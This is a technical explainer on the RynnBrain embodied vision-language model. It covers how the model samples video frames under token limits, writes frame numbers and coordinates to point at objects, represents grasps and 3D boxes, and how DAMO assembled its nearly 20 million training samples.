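| 4 minutes 16 seconds | 512 | 0.5 seconds | 256 × 192 | 12 × 35 |
| 10 minutes | 512 | 1.2 seconds | 256 × 192 | 12 × 35 |
| 1 hour | 512 | 7.0 seconds | 256 × 192 | 12 × 35 |

The 30-second clip keeps all its detail because each of its 60 frames needs only 300 blocks and could have up to 409. At the same resolution, a video longer than about 40 seconds loses detail because the software shrinks its frames to stay within the limit. Beyond 256 seconds, the frames stop shrinking and the gaps between them grow. For a ten-minute tour of a flat, the model therefore receives frames with about a sixth of the original pixels, more than a second apart.

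Merging frames in pairs would halve the number of tokens without changing the size of the pictures. A full video of 512 frames takes up 24,576 visual tokens if RynnBrain encodes every frame separately, and 12,288, an average of 24 per frame, if it merges pairs. With merging, the model has to work out from a single token which of two frames, half a second apart, an object appeared in. The newer base model, Qwen3.5, also merges frames. The documentation for Keras' *Qwen3_5VideoConverter*, a tool that prepares video for Qwen3.5, gives two frames per group as the default.

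DAMO chose these limits for its tests, but the network can take in more. In the video tests in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the Qwen Team allowed 2,048 frames and 224,000 tokens per video, about nine times DAMO's maximum even without merging. At two frames a second, 2,048 frames cover 17 minutes, with around 110 tokens per frame. RynnBrain users could raise the limits in the same way, but this would take more computation. Good results on such long inputs would also depend on how much of Qwen3-VL's long-video ability remained after DAMO's training.

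The Qwen Team tested only its largest Qwen3-VL model, which has 235 billion parameters, on finding one frame in a long video. DAMO built RynnBrain on much smaller Qwen3-VL models, so the test doesn't show how well those models can do this.

### The tighter limit in training

When DAMO trained the chain-of-point version, it again took two frames a second and allowed up to 2,048 frames. But the entire sequence, including the text, had to fit within 16,384 tokens. A video that reached the maximum number of frames would have at most

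16,384 / 2,048 = 8 tokens per frame.

Eight blocks make a picture of about 105 by 78 pixels, in which the bottle is less than 5 pixels wide. If the model merges frames in pairs, each pair can have 16 tokens. The picture can then be about 148 by 111 pixels, with the bottle about 7 pixels wide.

The real figures must be lower, because the request and the answer also use tokens. If DAMO kept Qwen3-VL's time labels, they use tokens too. At an assumed six tokens per label, the labels for 1,024 pairs of frames would take up 6,144 tokens, more than a third of the window.

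DAMO probably trained on few 17-minute videos, if any. In its tests, it required every frame to have at least 16 blocks. If the same minimum applied in training, 2,048 separate frames would need 32,768 tokens, twice the limit of 16,384. Merging the frames in pairs would bring the total down to exactly the limit, leaving no room for a question. The 2,048-frame figure is therefore best read as the maximum the software allows, not as evidence that the model learned to remember 17 minutes of video.

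A more realistic estimate uses 48 blocks per frame, the picture size in a full test video. At that size, 16,384 tokens hold 341 frames without merging, or just under three minutes of video, and 682 frames with merging, or a little under six minutes. Dang and colleagues give no limit on sequence length for the main training stage, but some of the training clips, those that taught the model to read text in video, last only 3 to 15 seconds.

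### Small objects

A picture of 256 by 192 pixels is good enough for recognising a sofa or a doorway, but much less suitable for a light switch, a key or the label on a jar. A key ring 20 pixels across in the original frame shrinks to 8 pixels, half the width of one encoder patch. The coordinates can also look more exact than the picture allows. On the scale from 0 to 1000, one pixel in a frame of this width spans almost four units, so the difference between 410 and 411 is only about a quarter of a pixel.

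DAMO evidently found that resolution matters for precise pointing. It raised the minimum image size to 1,024 blocks for RefSpatial-Bench and ShareRobot, two benchmarks with many pointing tasks. That is 21 times as many blocks as a frame gets in a full video. For single images in general, it allowed up to 16,384 blocks. A model that points accurately at an object in a photograph may therefore point less accurately at the same object in a long video, and scores from the two settings are hard to compare.

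One remedy would be for RynnBrain to find the right frame in the shrunken video, and for the robot's software to then send it the full-size original for a more exact box. The released models accept both kinds of input, so this needs no new training. Dang and colleagues do not report trying it, though, and it would only help if the model recognised the object in the shrunken frame.

### Long stays

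Spacing the frames equally works well for a short tour, where the view keeps changing, but badly for a robot that spends a day in a flat. If the robot stands at its charger for 50 minutes and drives around for ten, about 427 of the 512 frames from that hour show the view from the charger and only 85 show the rest of the flat.

Short events can be missing from the model's input because the frames from a video of T seconds are T/512 seconds apart. An event that stays in view for longer than this gap appears in at least one frame, but a shorter one can fall between frames. In an hour of video, the gap is 7 seconds, so something visible for 2 seconds has a little over a one in four chance of appearing in the input. In eight hours of video, the gap is 56 seconds, long enough for the robot to cross several rooms.

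The software could instead keep only the most recent 256 seconds at two frames a second. The model would then have a good record of the last few minutes, but no record of a bottle the robot passed five minutes ago. Spreading the frames over the whole stay also means that the software selects different frames as the video grows, so the model has to process the new selection from the start each time someone asks a question.

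A robot in daily use would need a rule for which pictures to keep and which to delete, and Dang and colleagues do not provide one. DAMO's video tests did not require such a rule because they use finished clips, whose length is known in advance. The planning version adds the dialogue so far, which records earlier steps but does not restore deleted pictures.

### Objects that move

If the robot turns away and the bottle stays where it is, the old frames still show its correct location. But if someone moves the bottle while the robot is in another room, the frames in the window show it only in its old place, and the model has no information that it was moved. Its answer can then match the video and still send the robot to the wrong spot.

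A bottle that moves in front of the camera is easier in principle, since the video shows both places. Frame 12 might show it on the floor and frame 50 on a shelf. The robot needs the later frame, which the model could identify from the order of the frames. DAMO's steel container example shows that the model can, at least sometimes, tell where an object came from and where it ended up.

But DAMO did not specifically train RynnBrain to choose the latest position. In its training examples for finding objects, the correct frame is the one that shows the object most clearly. If frame 12 is sharp and frame 50 is blurred, this could lead the model to point to the floor. DAMO's test of finding objects might not reveal the problem, because it accepts any frame in which annotators have marked the object, if the box fits. A user can ask where the bottle is now, or where it was last, but there is no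 separate score for such questions.

### What a map would add

DAMO used a map and an object tracker to prepare its training data. To create questions about distances and heights, it processed household videos with MASt3R-SLAM, a program that reconstructs a scene as a cloud of 3D points and calculates where the camera was. DAMO then placed the outlines of objects in this reconstruction and aligned it with the floor. For questions about single objects, it used SAM2, a model that can follow an object's outline through a video.

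The finished RynnBrain receives none of this and has to estimate from the frames what these programs calculated. A robot that kept such a map could store the bottle as a label with three coordinates, which would take up far less space than thousands of visual tokens. The robot could use the entry from any room, even after the software had deleted the video, and could update the position when it saw the bottle again.

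Errors in the estimated camera position distort a map, and objects that move while the robot films are hard to reconstruct. The software also has to decide in advance what to record. If it stores a sponge only as "sponge", the map can't be used later to find the brand, whereas a sharp enough video frame still shows the name on the packaging.

The two forms of memory could work together. The software could use a map or a list of past sightings to find the few frames that matter for a question, and RynnBrain could then examine these at high resolution. Dang and colleagues seem to expect something like this, since they list memory modules among the parts that future robot systems will probably have alongside a "brain". They do not say how such a module would store what the robot has seen or choose what to pass to RynnBrain.

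## How does RynnBrain point to a place in its video?

RynnBrain points to a place by writing a frame number and then coordinates within that frame. To point to a patterned pillow on a sofa, for example, it gave frame 7 and the point (347, 369). The frame number is needed because the camera moves, so the same coordinates can fall on different things in different frames.

Dang and colleagues built these two steps into the requests they used for training and testing. For an affordance point, for example, they ask the model to identify the key frame first and then predict one point. The key frame for an object is the one with the clearest view of it, while for a trajectory it is the frame where the movement starts. For a single photograph, the model leaves out the frame number.

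The model writes its answer from left to right and can't go back to change the frame, so the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct frame) × P(correct location, given that frame).

In DAMO's own tests, an answer with the wrong frame scores zero, however sensible the location looks. If a model found a suitable frame 80% of the time and then the right location 90% of the time, it would be right in 72% of cases. Choosing the frame evidently caused some trouble. When DAMO prepared the reinforcement learning for the chain-of-point version, it added examples in which an earlier version of the model had picked the wrong frame.

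### Five kinds of answer

The first RynnBrain has five formats for locations:

| Answer | Coordinates | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Two points | Opposite corners of an upright box |
| Area | Several points | Spots within a region, such as a free part of a table |
| Affordance | One point | Where to act on something |
| Trajectory | Up to ten points, in order | A path for a movement |
| Grasp | Four points | Corners of a tilted rectangle that shows how a gripper should close |

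The grasp format is for single images only. In every format, the model puts a label such as "object" or "area" in angle brackets before and after the coordinates, so that software can find them in a longer sentence. DAMO's templates have a colon and a semicolon between the frame number and the coordinates, but its showcase answers have a comma, so software that reads the answers should look for the labels and numbers and ignore the exact punctuation.

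A request for an object can name it or describe what it is for. In one example from RynnBrain-Bench, the correct answer for a beige ceramic mug is a box in frame 3 with corners at (460, 710) and (520, 820). In another, the question is which appliance to use for storing leftover fruit, and the answer is a tall box in frame 0, presumably around a refrigerator.

RynnBrain marks a free area, such as the floor between two sofas, with several points inside it. A box would probably include parts of the sofas. The points don't show how large the area is, so a robot putting down a large plate still has to check whether it fits. DAMO scores the points by the share that falls inside the region annotators marked, so four points close together can score as well as four that are spread out.

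RynnBrain also uses the area label when it locates written text in a video, but the training answers for that task come from outlines that annotators drew around the text. The label alone therefore doesn't show whether the points lie inside a region or along its edge, so software must also keep a record of the request.

The order of the points in a trajectory matters. Vertical coordinates increase towards the bottom of the picture, so the path for the black chopsticks rises as the coordinate goes from 404 to 354, then descends as it goes to 465, much as a hand would lift them and lower them into the rack. The path doesn't include timing, so the controller has to set the speed.

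DAMO's location templates don't include a "not found" answer. If someone asks for a bottle that the robot never passed, the model may put a box around something else. It would be safer to first ask the model whether the video shows a bottle, although it could get that wrong too.

### From coordinates to pixels

To convert an answer into pixels, software multiplies each coordinate by the width or height of the picture and divides by 1000. If the frame with the pillow measures 1280 by 720 pixels, the point (347, 369) is at

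347 / 1000 × 1280 = 444 pixels from the left,

369 / 1000 × 720 = 266 pixels from the top.

In this frame, one unit on the scale is 1.28 pixels wide and 0.72 pixels high. Rounding to a whole number shifts a point by at most 0.64 pixels horizontally and 0.36 vertically, too little to matter for a pillow or even a light switch.

The scale, which RynnBrain shares with Qwen3-VL, also makes it easy to switch between video sizes. If the software shrinks the video before passing it to the model, it can apply the model's coordinates unchanged to the full-size original. The model may place the point less accurately in the smaller picture, but the conversion adds no error.

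The horizontal and vertical units differ in length, so a box's proportions in these coordinates can differ from its shape in the frame. The mug's box is 60 units wide and 110 units high, but in a 1280 by 720 frame it would measure 77 by 79 pixels, which is almost square. Software should convert coordinates to pixels before it calculates any distance or angle.

### Why whole numbers make pointing a language task

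Rounding positions to whole numbers leaves only 1,001 possible values for each coordinate, so the model can predict them as it predicts words. It writes the horizontal value first and uses it to predict the vertical one.

RynnBrain therefore doesn't need a separate output head, the small network that many object detectors use to calculate box positions. A model with five kinds of location might otherwise need several. RynnBrain can also put a box in the middle of a written plan, and a user can copy that box into the next question. DAMO can add new kinds of answer just by training the model on examples of them, as it did for RynnBrain 1.1.

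Predicting tokens also helps when a request has more than one good answer. Suppose two identical bowls stand on a table, one at 200 on the horizontal scale and one at 800, and each is the correct answer in half of the training examples. An output head trained to minimise the squared distance to the correct answer does best by predicting the average, 500, which is on the empty table between the bowls. A model that predicts tokens can give each bowl a probability of 50% and then choose one.

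The drawback is that the training loss doesn't depend on how far off a wrong answer is. Suppose the correct value is 410 and two models give it a probability of 10%. One spreads the remaining 90% over the other numbers from 405 to 415, and the other puts it all on 900. Their loss is the same, but in a frame 1280 pixels wide, the first model would miss by about 6 pixels at most, while the second would usually miss by 627.

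The training data partly make up for this. Annotators don't all click on the same part of a handle, so similar pictures come with answers such as 408, 410 and 413. A model gets the lowest average loss by spreading its probability over that range, which teaches it to treat neighbouring numbers as similar. This works less well for rare objects. DAMO also dealt with the problem directly in the chain-of-point version, using reinforcement learning that gives higher rewards to affordance points and trajectories closer to the correct ones.

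Distance in the picture isn't a perfect measure of how much a pointing error matters to a robot. An error of ten pixels makes little difference on a pillow, but on a mug it may move the point from the handle to the hole inside it.

This design seems sensible for a model that has to combine language with many kinds of location. Dang and colleagues report no comparison with a version that has a separate output head, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost. In most tests the model always took the most probable token, but on some pointing tests they found that it scored better, though they don't say by how much, with a little randomness, at a "temperature" of 0.2. At that setting, a token that was twice as probable as another becomes 32 times as probable, so the model still almost always picks the more probable of the two.

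### Are coordinate tokens new vocabulary?

The evidence suggests that RynnBrain writes coordinates in ordinary digits. Dang and colleagues call them "discrete coordinate tokens", which sounds as if DAMO had added 1,001 entries to the model's vocabulary, one for each number.

Alibaba DAMO Academy's example code for RynnBrain 1.1 removes all special tokens when it converts the model's output into text. The printed result is supposed to contain a box with its labels, so neither the labels nor the numbers can be special tokens. The code loads the model with standard Hugging Face software and has no extra step for decoding positions.

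The first version also used plain text. Dang and colleagues write that the VLA receives its points in a "text-based format". In some tests, they asked RynnBrain for points in JSON, a common text format for data, or as a list in square brackets.

This evidence is indirect, because DAMO could have added the numbers as ordinary vocabulary entries, which the setting would not remove. Anyone who downloads a model can settle the question by running "347" through its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The result will be one token if the model has a dedicated token for each coordinate, or three if it splits numbers into digits, as Qwen models usually do.

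For the training loss, the difference is smaller than it seems. If the model writes 410 as three digits, the total loss for the number is

−log P(4) − log P(1, given 4) − log P(0, given 41) = −log P(410).

The loss still depends only on the probability of the correct number, so a near miss gets no credit in either case. Qwen3-VL could already use digits, whereas it would have had to learn new tokens from scratch. But digits reflect distance poorly, since 399 and 400 are neighbours with no digit in common, while 400 and 499 share their first digit. Digits also make answers longer. The 20 numbers in a ten-point trajectory take up to 60 tokens, not counting brackets and commas.

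### What a point leaves open

A point in a picture gives a direction from the camera but no distance. The pillow's point is 196 pixels to the left of the centre of the frame and 94 pixels above it. For a simple camera, the sideways distance in the room is

X = (u − u₀) × Z / f,

where u − u₀ is the distance from the centre in pixels, Z is how far the point is in front of the camera, and f is the focal length in pixels. The same formula works for the height. With an assumed focal length of 900 pixels, the point could be in any of these places:

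| Distance in front of the camera | To the left | Above the camera's line of sight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 22 cm | 10 cm |
| 2 metres | 44 cm | 21 cm |
| 3 metres | 65 cm | 31 cm |

A robot with a depth camera can look up the distance at that pixel. This works well in the middle of an object, such as a pillow, but can fail at an edge. If the point misses a cup by three pixels, the camera may return the distance to the wall behind it. DAMO's first VLA instead had to estimate distance from its three cameras' images.

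Trajectories have the same ambiguity. When the path of the chopsticks goes up in the picture, the hand could be lifting them or moving them towards the back of the table. A person can guess from the request that the chopsticks should rise, but the coordinates are the same in both cases.

Even a point with a known depth doesn't fully specify a grasp. A grasp with a simple two-fingered gripper takes seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens. The point and its depth give only the position. To pick up a bottle, the robot still has to choose whether to approach from above or from the side, and how wide to open the gripper. If a vase stands in front of the bottle, the robot also has to find a way around it. The bottle may also be out of the arm's reach.

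### From a grasp rectangle to a contact point

DAMO tried to provide more of this information with the first RynnBrain's grasp rectangle. The training data described each rectangle with five numbers: two for the centre, one each for the width and height, and one for the angle. DAMO converted these into four corners, which take eight numbers. The extra numbers add no information, and if one corner is slightly off, the shape is no longer a rectangle.

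The coordinate scale makes this harder in wide pictures. In a 1280 by 720 frame, a square standing on one corner, 200 pixels wide and 200 pixels high, becomes a diamond 156 units wide and 278 units high. DAMO's grasp images were all 416 by 416 pixels, so the model had no grasp examples to learn this adjustment from.

Li and colleagues dropped the grasp rectangle for RynnBrain 1.1, mainly because an object usually has many good grasps. A robot can pick up a broom by the middle of the handle or a little to the left. Tests compare the predicted rectangle with a reference rectangle by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. A good grip elsewhere on the handle may therefore score zero.

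Li and colleagues also object that the size of the rectangle depends on the gripper and on the conventions of each dataset. If two rectangles have the same centre and angle but one is twice as wide, their overlap is only 0.5, even though the robot would put its gripper in the same place.

These objections may explain part of the first version's low grasp scores. RynnBrain-8B scored 26.6 out of 100 on the Cornell-Grasp test and 14.1 on VMRD-Grasp, compared with 21.2 and 7.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Some answers marked wrong might have worked on a real robot, but the scores can't show how many.

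RynnBrain 1.1 instead gives a contact point and an angle, written as (x, y), θ. The point is the centre of the grasp, and θ is the angle of the line between the gripper's two fingers, as seen in the image. This format uses three numbers instead of eight, and the three can't be inconsistent with each other. It no longer indicates how far to open the gripper, but this is a small loss because a width in pixels can't be converted into centimetres without knowing the depth.

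If the camera looks straight down at a table and the gripper also comes from above, θ is the angle to which the gripper should turn. If the camera looks from the side, software has to work out how the line in the picture relates to the gripper's real orientation. Li and colleagues say that the format does not describe a complete grasp, and they leave the depth, approach direction, gripper opening, collisions and limits of the arm to the controller.

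The evidence for the new format is thin so far. Li and colleagues show selected examples from the 9B model, which picks the handle when asked to pick up a mug and adapts its answer when the mug is upside down. They give no score because there is no standard measure of whether a contact point would work, and measuring the distance to a single correct answer would again penalise other good grasps. A direct test would count how often a robot lifts the object when it closes its gripper at the predicted points.

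Their robot experiments don't fill this gap, because the success rates don't measure how good the predicted contact points are. In the input format they print for the new VLA, the instruction is an ordinary sentence about pouring wine, without coordinates. Learning to predict contact points may still have helped the VLA indirectly by teaching the base model where and how to hold things, which is one of Li and colleagues' reasons for adding the task.

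### Boxes in three dimensions

The 2B and 9B versions of RynnBrain 1.1 can also describe an object with a three-dimensional box. Three numbers give the position of the box's centre relative to the camera, three give its size and three give its rotation. Positions and sizes are in metres. As with coordinates in the picture, the model writes these values as whole numbers within a fixed range, so it needs no separate output head. If the range had 1,000 steps and covered ten metres, for example, each step would be one centimetre.

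The model receives a single image, a description of the object and the camera's intrinsics, which include its focal length. It needs the focal length because the height of an object in the picture is

h = f × H / Z,

where H is its real height and Z its distance. With a focal length of 900 pixels, a 25-centimetre bottle one metre away is 225 pixels high, and so is a 50-centimetre bottle two metres away. The formula alone can't tell them apart. The model also has to use what it has learned about the usual size of bottles and any clues in the rest of the scene.

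A 3D box could help a robot find a bottle it saw in an old video frame. RynnBrain would first have to find the key frame and predict the bottle's 3D box in it. If the robot had recorded where its camera was at the time, software could then convert the box into a location in the flat and store it on a map. Li and colleagues tested the boxes on single images and do not report combining these steps. The box also does not describe the shape of the object inside it, so it does not show where a mug's handle is or how to get past the things around the mug.

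Li and colleagues tested the boxes on SUN RGB-D, a collection of indoor scenes, and on WildDet3D-Bench, which covers a wider range of objects. The score on each is a form of average precision (AP), which combines how many objects a model finds with how many of its boxes are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | SUN RGB-D (AP@15) | WildDet3D-Bench (AP3D) |
|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain 1.1-2B | 34.28 | 17.36 |
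| RynnBrain 1.1-9B | 41.12 | 23.44 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER | 48.3 | – |
| Seed1.5-VL | 33.5 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 32.5 | – |
| WildDet3D detector | – | 22.6 |

The 9B model scores about 7 points below Gemini Robotics-ER, Google's closed model for robots, on SUN RGB-D. Both RynnBrain models did better than the general-purpose Seed1.5-VL and Gemini 2.0 Pro, but those two models were fairly old by July 2026. Li and colleagues compared RynnBrain with the newer Gemini 3 Pro in their other tests.

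On WildDet3D-Bench, the 9B model narrowly beat a specialised detector that had received additional training on similar data. This is a good result for a model that also does many other tasks, but about a million of RynnBrain's 3D training images came from the WildDet3D project's data, so it too had trained on data similar to the test's.

AP@15 is also lenient for large objects. It normally counts a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 15%, measured by volume. A cube-shaped box one metre wide can therefore be off by 73 centimetres in one direction and still pass. For a box 8 centimetres wide, about the width of a bottle, the limit is just under 6 centimetres, or 3% of the distance if the bottle is two metres away. An error of that size could still make a gripper close beside the bottle and miss it.

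## What data taught RynnBrain to understand and locate things in the physical world?

Each of RynnBrain's 19.89 million training samples combines an image or video with a request and the correct answer. Dang and colleagues took most of these from public collections, but they also made around 4.6 million of their own, mainly from video and photographs of homes. The samples fall into four groups:

| Group | Samples | Share | Example of a request |
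|---|---|---|---|
| General images and video | 4.80 million | 24.1% | Describe a video |
| Understanding scenes | 7.67 million | 38.6% | Estimate the distance between two objects |
| Location | 7.26 million | 36.5% | Point to the handle of a drawer |
| Planning | 0.16 million | 0.8% | Write the next step in tidying a sink |

DAMO's loss gives every sample the same weight, so if DAMO used all samples equally often, each group's share in the table is also its share of the training. A batch of 1,024 samples contains on average 247 general samples, 395 on understanding scenes, 374 on location and 8 on planning. The base models get little practice in planning, but the planning version gets further training of its own.

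### Why DAMO kept general data

The general samples come from public collections such as CinePile, which contains film clips, and YouCook2, which contains cooking videos. They help RynnBrain keep Qwen3-VL's broad abilities, because every update changes parameters that the model uses for many tasks. If all the samples were about rooms and objects, the model could gradually lose skills such as describing a film or reading a chart, because the loss would not rise as those skills got worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

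RynnBrain-8B seems to have lost little of its base model's general ability. It averages 78.7 on eight tests of general image and video understanding, compared with 79.5 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The general data probably helped, but the low learning rates may have too. Dang and colleagues report no training run without the general data, so their results don't separate the two effects.

### How DAMO made questions about objects

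The 7.67 million samples on understanding scenes cover first-person tasks (2.77 million), space (2.50 million), objects (1.10 million), written text (1.00 million) and counting (0.30 million). The task samples all come from public collections of videos of people or robots doing something, and DAMO left out videos shorter than three seconds. DAMO added its own data for the other four subjects.

*RynnEC* (Dang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier DAMO model for household video and how the team made its training data. DAMO used the same main tools to make RynnBrain's questions about objects and space, though it may have changed some settings.

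For RynnEC, the team filmed 20,832 videos in more than 200 homes. They divided each home into zones, filmed routes through one to three of them, and varied the lighting and camera height. Each video had to include camera turns and at least two close-ups, to resemble what a working robot films. The team cut the videos into 40-second pieces. If DAMO cut its household videos to the same length for RynnBrain, they gave the model practice in remembering things for less than a minute.

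Suppose one of these pieces shows a kitchen with a blue mug. Qwen2.5-VL, an older Alibaba VLM, first lists the objects in the video. For RynnEC, it received two sets of eight frames and listed up to 20 objects for each. The team told it to leave out rooms and parts of objects, so the list could include "mug" and "cupboard" but not "kitchen" or "handle".

Grounding DINO 1.5, a program that finds objects by name, then looks for the mug and draws a box around it. SAM2 turns the box into an exact outline, or mask, and follows the mug through the video. In RynnEC, Grounding DINO searched one frame per second and SAM2 tracked objects through the frames in between. If a new mask overlapped an existing one enough, the software treated them as the same object. SAM2 also followed each newly found object back through the previous four seconds, in case Grounding DINO had missed it.

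If the camera turns away from a mug and back, SAM2 may treat the mug as a new object. DAMO therefore kept at most two objects of each type per video. This reduces duplicates, but a video of six similar chairs then provides questions about only two of them.

Qwen2.5-VL next writes questions and answers about the mug, covering properties such as colour, material, position and use. For RynnEC, it received eight views of each object from different parts of the video. The software chose frames in which the object was large and close to the centre. Half the views showed the object cut out from its surroundings, and half showed it in a red box with the background dimmed.

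Finally, people filtered the questions, leaving 712,000 samples for RynnBrain. At an assumed ten seconds per question, checking that many would take almost 2,000 hours, which suggests why DAMO used models for most of the work and people mainly to check it.

The finished sample identifies the mug by a frame number and a box, so RynnBrain doesn't need the separate network component that RynnEC used to take masks as input.

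DAMO used the same masks for 300,000 samples that teach RynnBrain to find objects. For each sample, the model Qwen3 wrote a description of the object, and the correct answer is a frame and a box. Some descriptions name the object, while others describe a situation. In an example from RynnEC, the question for a pen holder is where to store a pencil after writing.

The counting data include 42,000 questions about DAMO's own household videos, all checked by people, and 222,000 from Molmo2, a public collection. Counting needs the human check because a duplicate mask could cause one mug to be counted twice.

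### How DAMO measured distances without a tape measure

For questions about distance, DAMO took measurements from 3D reconstructions made with MASt3R-SLAM (Murai and Dexheimer, 2024). This program uses a neural network to compare two frames at a time and estimate the 3D position of what they show. It then combines the results from many pairs into a set of 3D points called a point cloud.

Each pixel inside the mask of the mug corresponds to a point in this cloud, and together these points show where the mug is.

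The point cloud may be tilted, because its axes depend on how the camera was held at the start. To level it, the software looks for the floor using RANSAC, which repeatedly picks a few points at random, fits a plane through them and counts how many other points are close to that plane. It then keeps the plane with the most points close to it.

A room has many flat surfaces, so for RynnEC the software ran this search ten times, each time removing the points of the plane it had just found. It then chose the plane that best matched the camera's initial upright direction and rotated the point cloud to make that plane level.

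A table top is parallel to the floor, so the software could mistake it for the floor. The vertical direction and the difference in height between two objects would still be right, but an object's height above the floor would be wrong.

With the room measured, the software can fill in question templates. Suppose the centre of the mug is at (1.20, 0.50, 0.70) and the centre of a kettle is at (2.00, 1.10, 0.90), with all values in metres and the last one giving the height. The distance between them is

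√((2.00 − 1.20)² + (1.10 − 0.50)² + (0.90 − 0.70)²) = √(0.64 + 0.36 + 0.04) ≈ 1.02 metres.

These positions are invented, but the distance between them matches the answer to DAMO's showcase question about two objects. The software inserts each object's frame number and box into a question such as "How far apart are the centres of A and B?" and stores 1.02 metres as the correct answer.

The same two points show that the kettle is 20 centimetres higher than the mug. With the camera's position and direction, the software can also generate questions about which object is nearer to the robot or how far the robot must turn to face the mug. For RynnEC, the team wrote 30 question templates, each with at least three wordings. Some are for questions about hypothetical movements, such as where an object would be after a 90-degree turn to the left.

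RynnBrain never gets the point cloud, so it has to learn which clues in the pictures go with which distances.

DAMO made 855,000 of these samples from video and 272,000 from still images. Dang, Yuan and colleagues had added single-image questions to RynnEC's training because they are easier and could help the model learn to answer the harder questions about video. The other roughly 1.4 million spatial samples come from public collections.

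### When a metre is not quite a metre

The distances are only as good as the reconstruction. *OnlineHMR* (2026), which presents a method for reconstructing people's movements from video, uses MASt3R-SLAM too and explains that the program doesn't guarantee the right scale. The whole room can come out slightly too large or too small. If every length is wrong by a factor s, a true distance d becomes

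d′ = s × d.

With s = 1.1, for example, the distance between the mug and the kettle becomes 1.12 metres instead of 1.02. The answers to questions about which object is closer or higher remain correct, because all lengths change by the same factor.

The scale was close to correct in most of the test videos for *OnlineHMR*, but it was less reliable in videos with a lot of movement or surfaces with little texture. DAMO's home tours probably contain little movement, but many homes have plain white walls. Dang and colleagues describe no step that corrects the scale, so some of the training answers in metres are probably wrong. RynnBrain's judgement of which object is closer therefore seems a safer guide for a robot than its estimate of the exact distance.

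The calculated centre of an object can also be wrong. If the camera films only the front of a cupboard 60 centimetres deep, the point cloud has no points for the back, and averaging the visible points would put the centre almost 30 centimetres too far forward. Dang and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the centres, so it is unclear whether this affected their data.

### Reading text in a moving picture

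For questions about written text, DAMO used first-person videos from the public collections Ego4D, Charades-Ego and EPIC-KITCHENS. A program called GoMatching found text in the videos, and DAMO cut out 85,324 clips of 3 to 15 seconds that contained text. For each clip, people copied out the text, drew an outline around it and marked the frame where it first appears and the frame where it is clearest.

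OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then wrote 256,000 questions that a person might ask while doing something, like the showcase question about the sponge. DAMO filtered out questions that the model could answer without the video. It made another 722,000 questions from templates, in which the model has to read a piece of text, identify when it appears, confirm its wording or choose the right text from several options.

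This comes to 978,000 questions, more than 11 per clip. In about 85,000 of them, roughly one per clip, the model must locate the text by giving a frame and coordinates. It answers the rest in words.

People supplied the correct text here, so these labels are more reliable than those that depend on what a VLM recognised. Even so, the data did not improve RynnBrain's score on EgoTextVQA, a test of questions about text in first-person indoor video. RynnBrain-8B scored 31.6 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 38.9. One possible reason is that almost three quarters of the training questions came from templates, many of which need only a short answer, while DAMO's prompt for EgoTextVQA calls for as much detail as possible.

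### Video and still images in the location data

Most of the 7.26 million location samples use a single picture. The following numbers come from Dang and colleagues' descriptions of each kind of data:

| What the model locates | Samples from video | Samples from still images |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 300,000 | about 900,000 |
| Areas | 228,000 | about 2.65 million |
| Affordance points | 6,000 | 736,000 |
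| Trajectories | 6,000 | at least 507,000 |
| Grasps | none | 1.3 million |

Molmo2 supplied 222,000 of the video samples for areas, and DAMO supplied only 6,000. Each of DAMO's own video samples for areas, affordance points and trajectories started with a clip from a home tour. A language model wrote an instruction, such as to turn off the light, and a person marked the right place or path.

This is slow work, because the person has to compare frames as well as choose a point. Still images don't require choosing a frame, and DAMO made 476,000 affordance samples and 507,000 trajectory samples from pictures of indoor scenes. Dang and colleagues say they used a similar method for these, but not how many of the points and paths people drew or checked. The affordance data also include 260,000 still-image samples from the public collection RoboAfford++, and the trajectory data include 13,000 samples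 from another public collection, FSD.

The grasp samples come from Grasp-Anything, a public collection built with the help of large AI models. It includes several possible grasps for some objects, but DAMO kept only the one with the highest score, which teaches the model that each object has one correct grasp. To teach the model to understand varied requests, DAMO wrote them in different styles: 40% name the object, 30% also describe the scene and 30% explain what the robot should do.

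### What this means for pointing across time

The small number of video samples matters because RynnBrain has to choose the right frame before it can point to a place in it. From a photograph of a light switch, the model can learn where to press, but it gets no practice in finding the frame that shows the switch. Each training batch of 1,024 contains about 38 affordance samples from still images, while an affordance sample from video appears only about once every three batches.

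RynnBrain can partly make up for this with what it learns from other tasks. The 300,000 video samples for objects, 228,000 for areas and 85,000 for written text all require it to choose a frame. To turn off a light, it can look for the frame with the clearest view of the switch, as it would for any object, and then use what it has learned from photographs to choose the point in that frame.

This works less well for trajectories, whose start and destination may appear in different frames, as in DAMO's example of the chopsticks and the rack. RynnBrain can learn from still images what a sensible path looks like, but not how to combine two views. Its training for that comes from 6,000 trajectory samples and whatever it learns from the questions about space.

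RynnBrain-8B's gains over Qwen3-VL-8B on DAMO's own video tests fit this explanation:

| Test | Video samples in training | Gain over Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | 228,000 | 26.2 points |
| Objects | 300,000 | 18.8 points |
| Affordance points | 6,000 | 7.5 points |
| Trajectories | 6,000 | 1.1 points |

Scores improved much more on the two tasks with hundreds of thousands of video samples than on the two with 6,000. But this compares only four results, and the tests use different scoring rules. There was also less room for improvement on affordance points, where Qwen3-VL scored 82.9 out of 100 without DAMO's training.

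Experiments with RynnEC give some further reason to think that more video data would help. Dang, Yuan and colleagues trained the model on increasing amounts of their data, from 20% to 100%, and it improved on every type of task, though the gains shrank. They suspected that the tasks it did worst on had too little data. For RynnBrain, the obvious data to add first would be trajectories that involve more than one frame.

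Li and colleagues added a new source of trajectories, MolmoAct, to the training data for RynnBrain 1.1. The 9B model scored 70.0 on DAMO's trajectory test, compared with 64.5 for the first RynnBrain-8B. But it also started from a newer base model, so the new data may explain only part of the improvement.

### Numbers that do not match

Dang and colleagues describe each kind of data in their text and also list the totals in a table. For several kinds, the two do not agree:

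| Data | Sum of the amounts in the text | Amount in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | 2.88 million | 3.37 million |
| Affordance points | 0.74 million | 1.13 million |
| Grasps | 1.3 million | 1.00 million |
| Trajectories | 0.53 million | 0.56 million |
| Counting | 0.26 million | 0.30 million |

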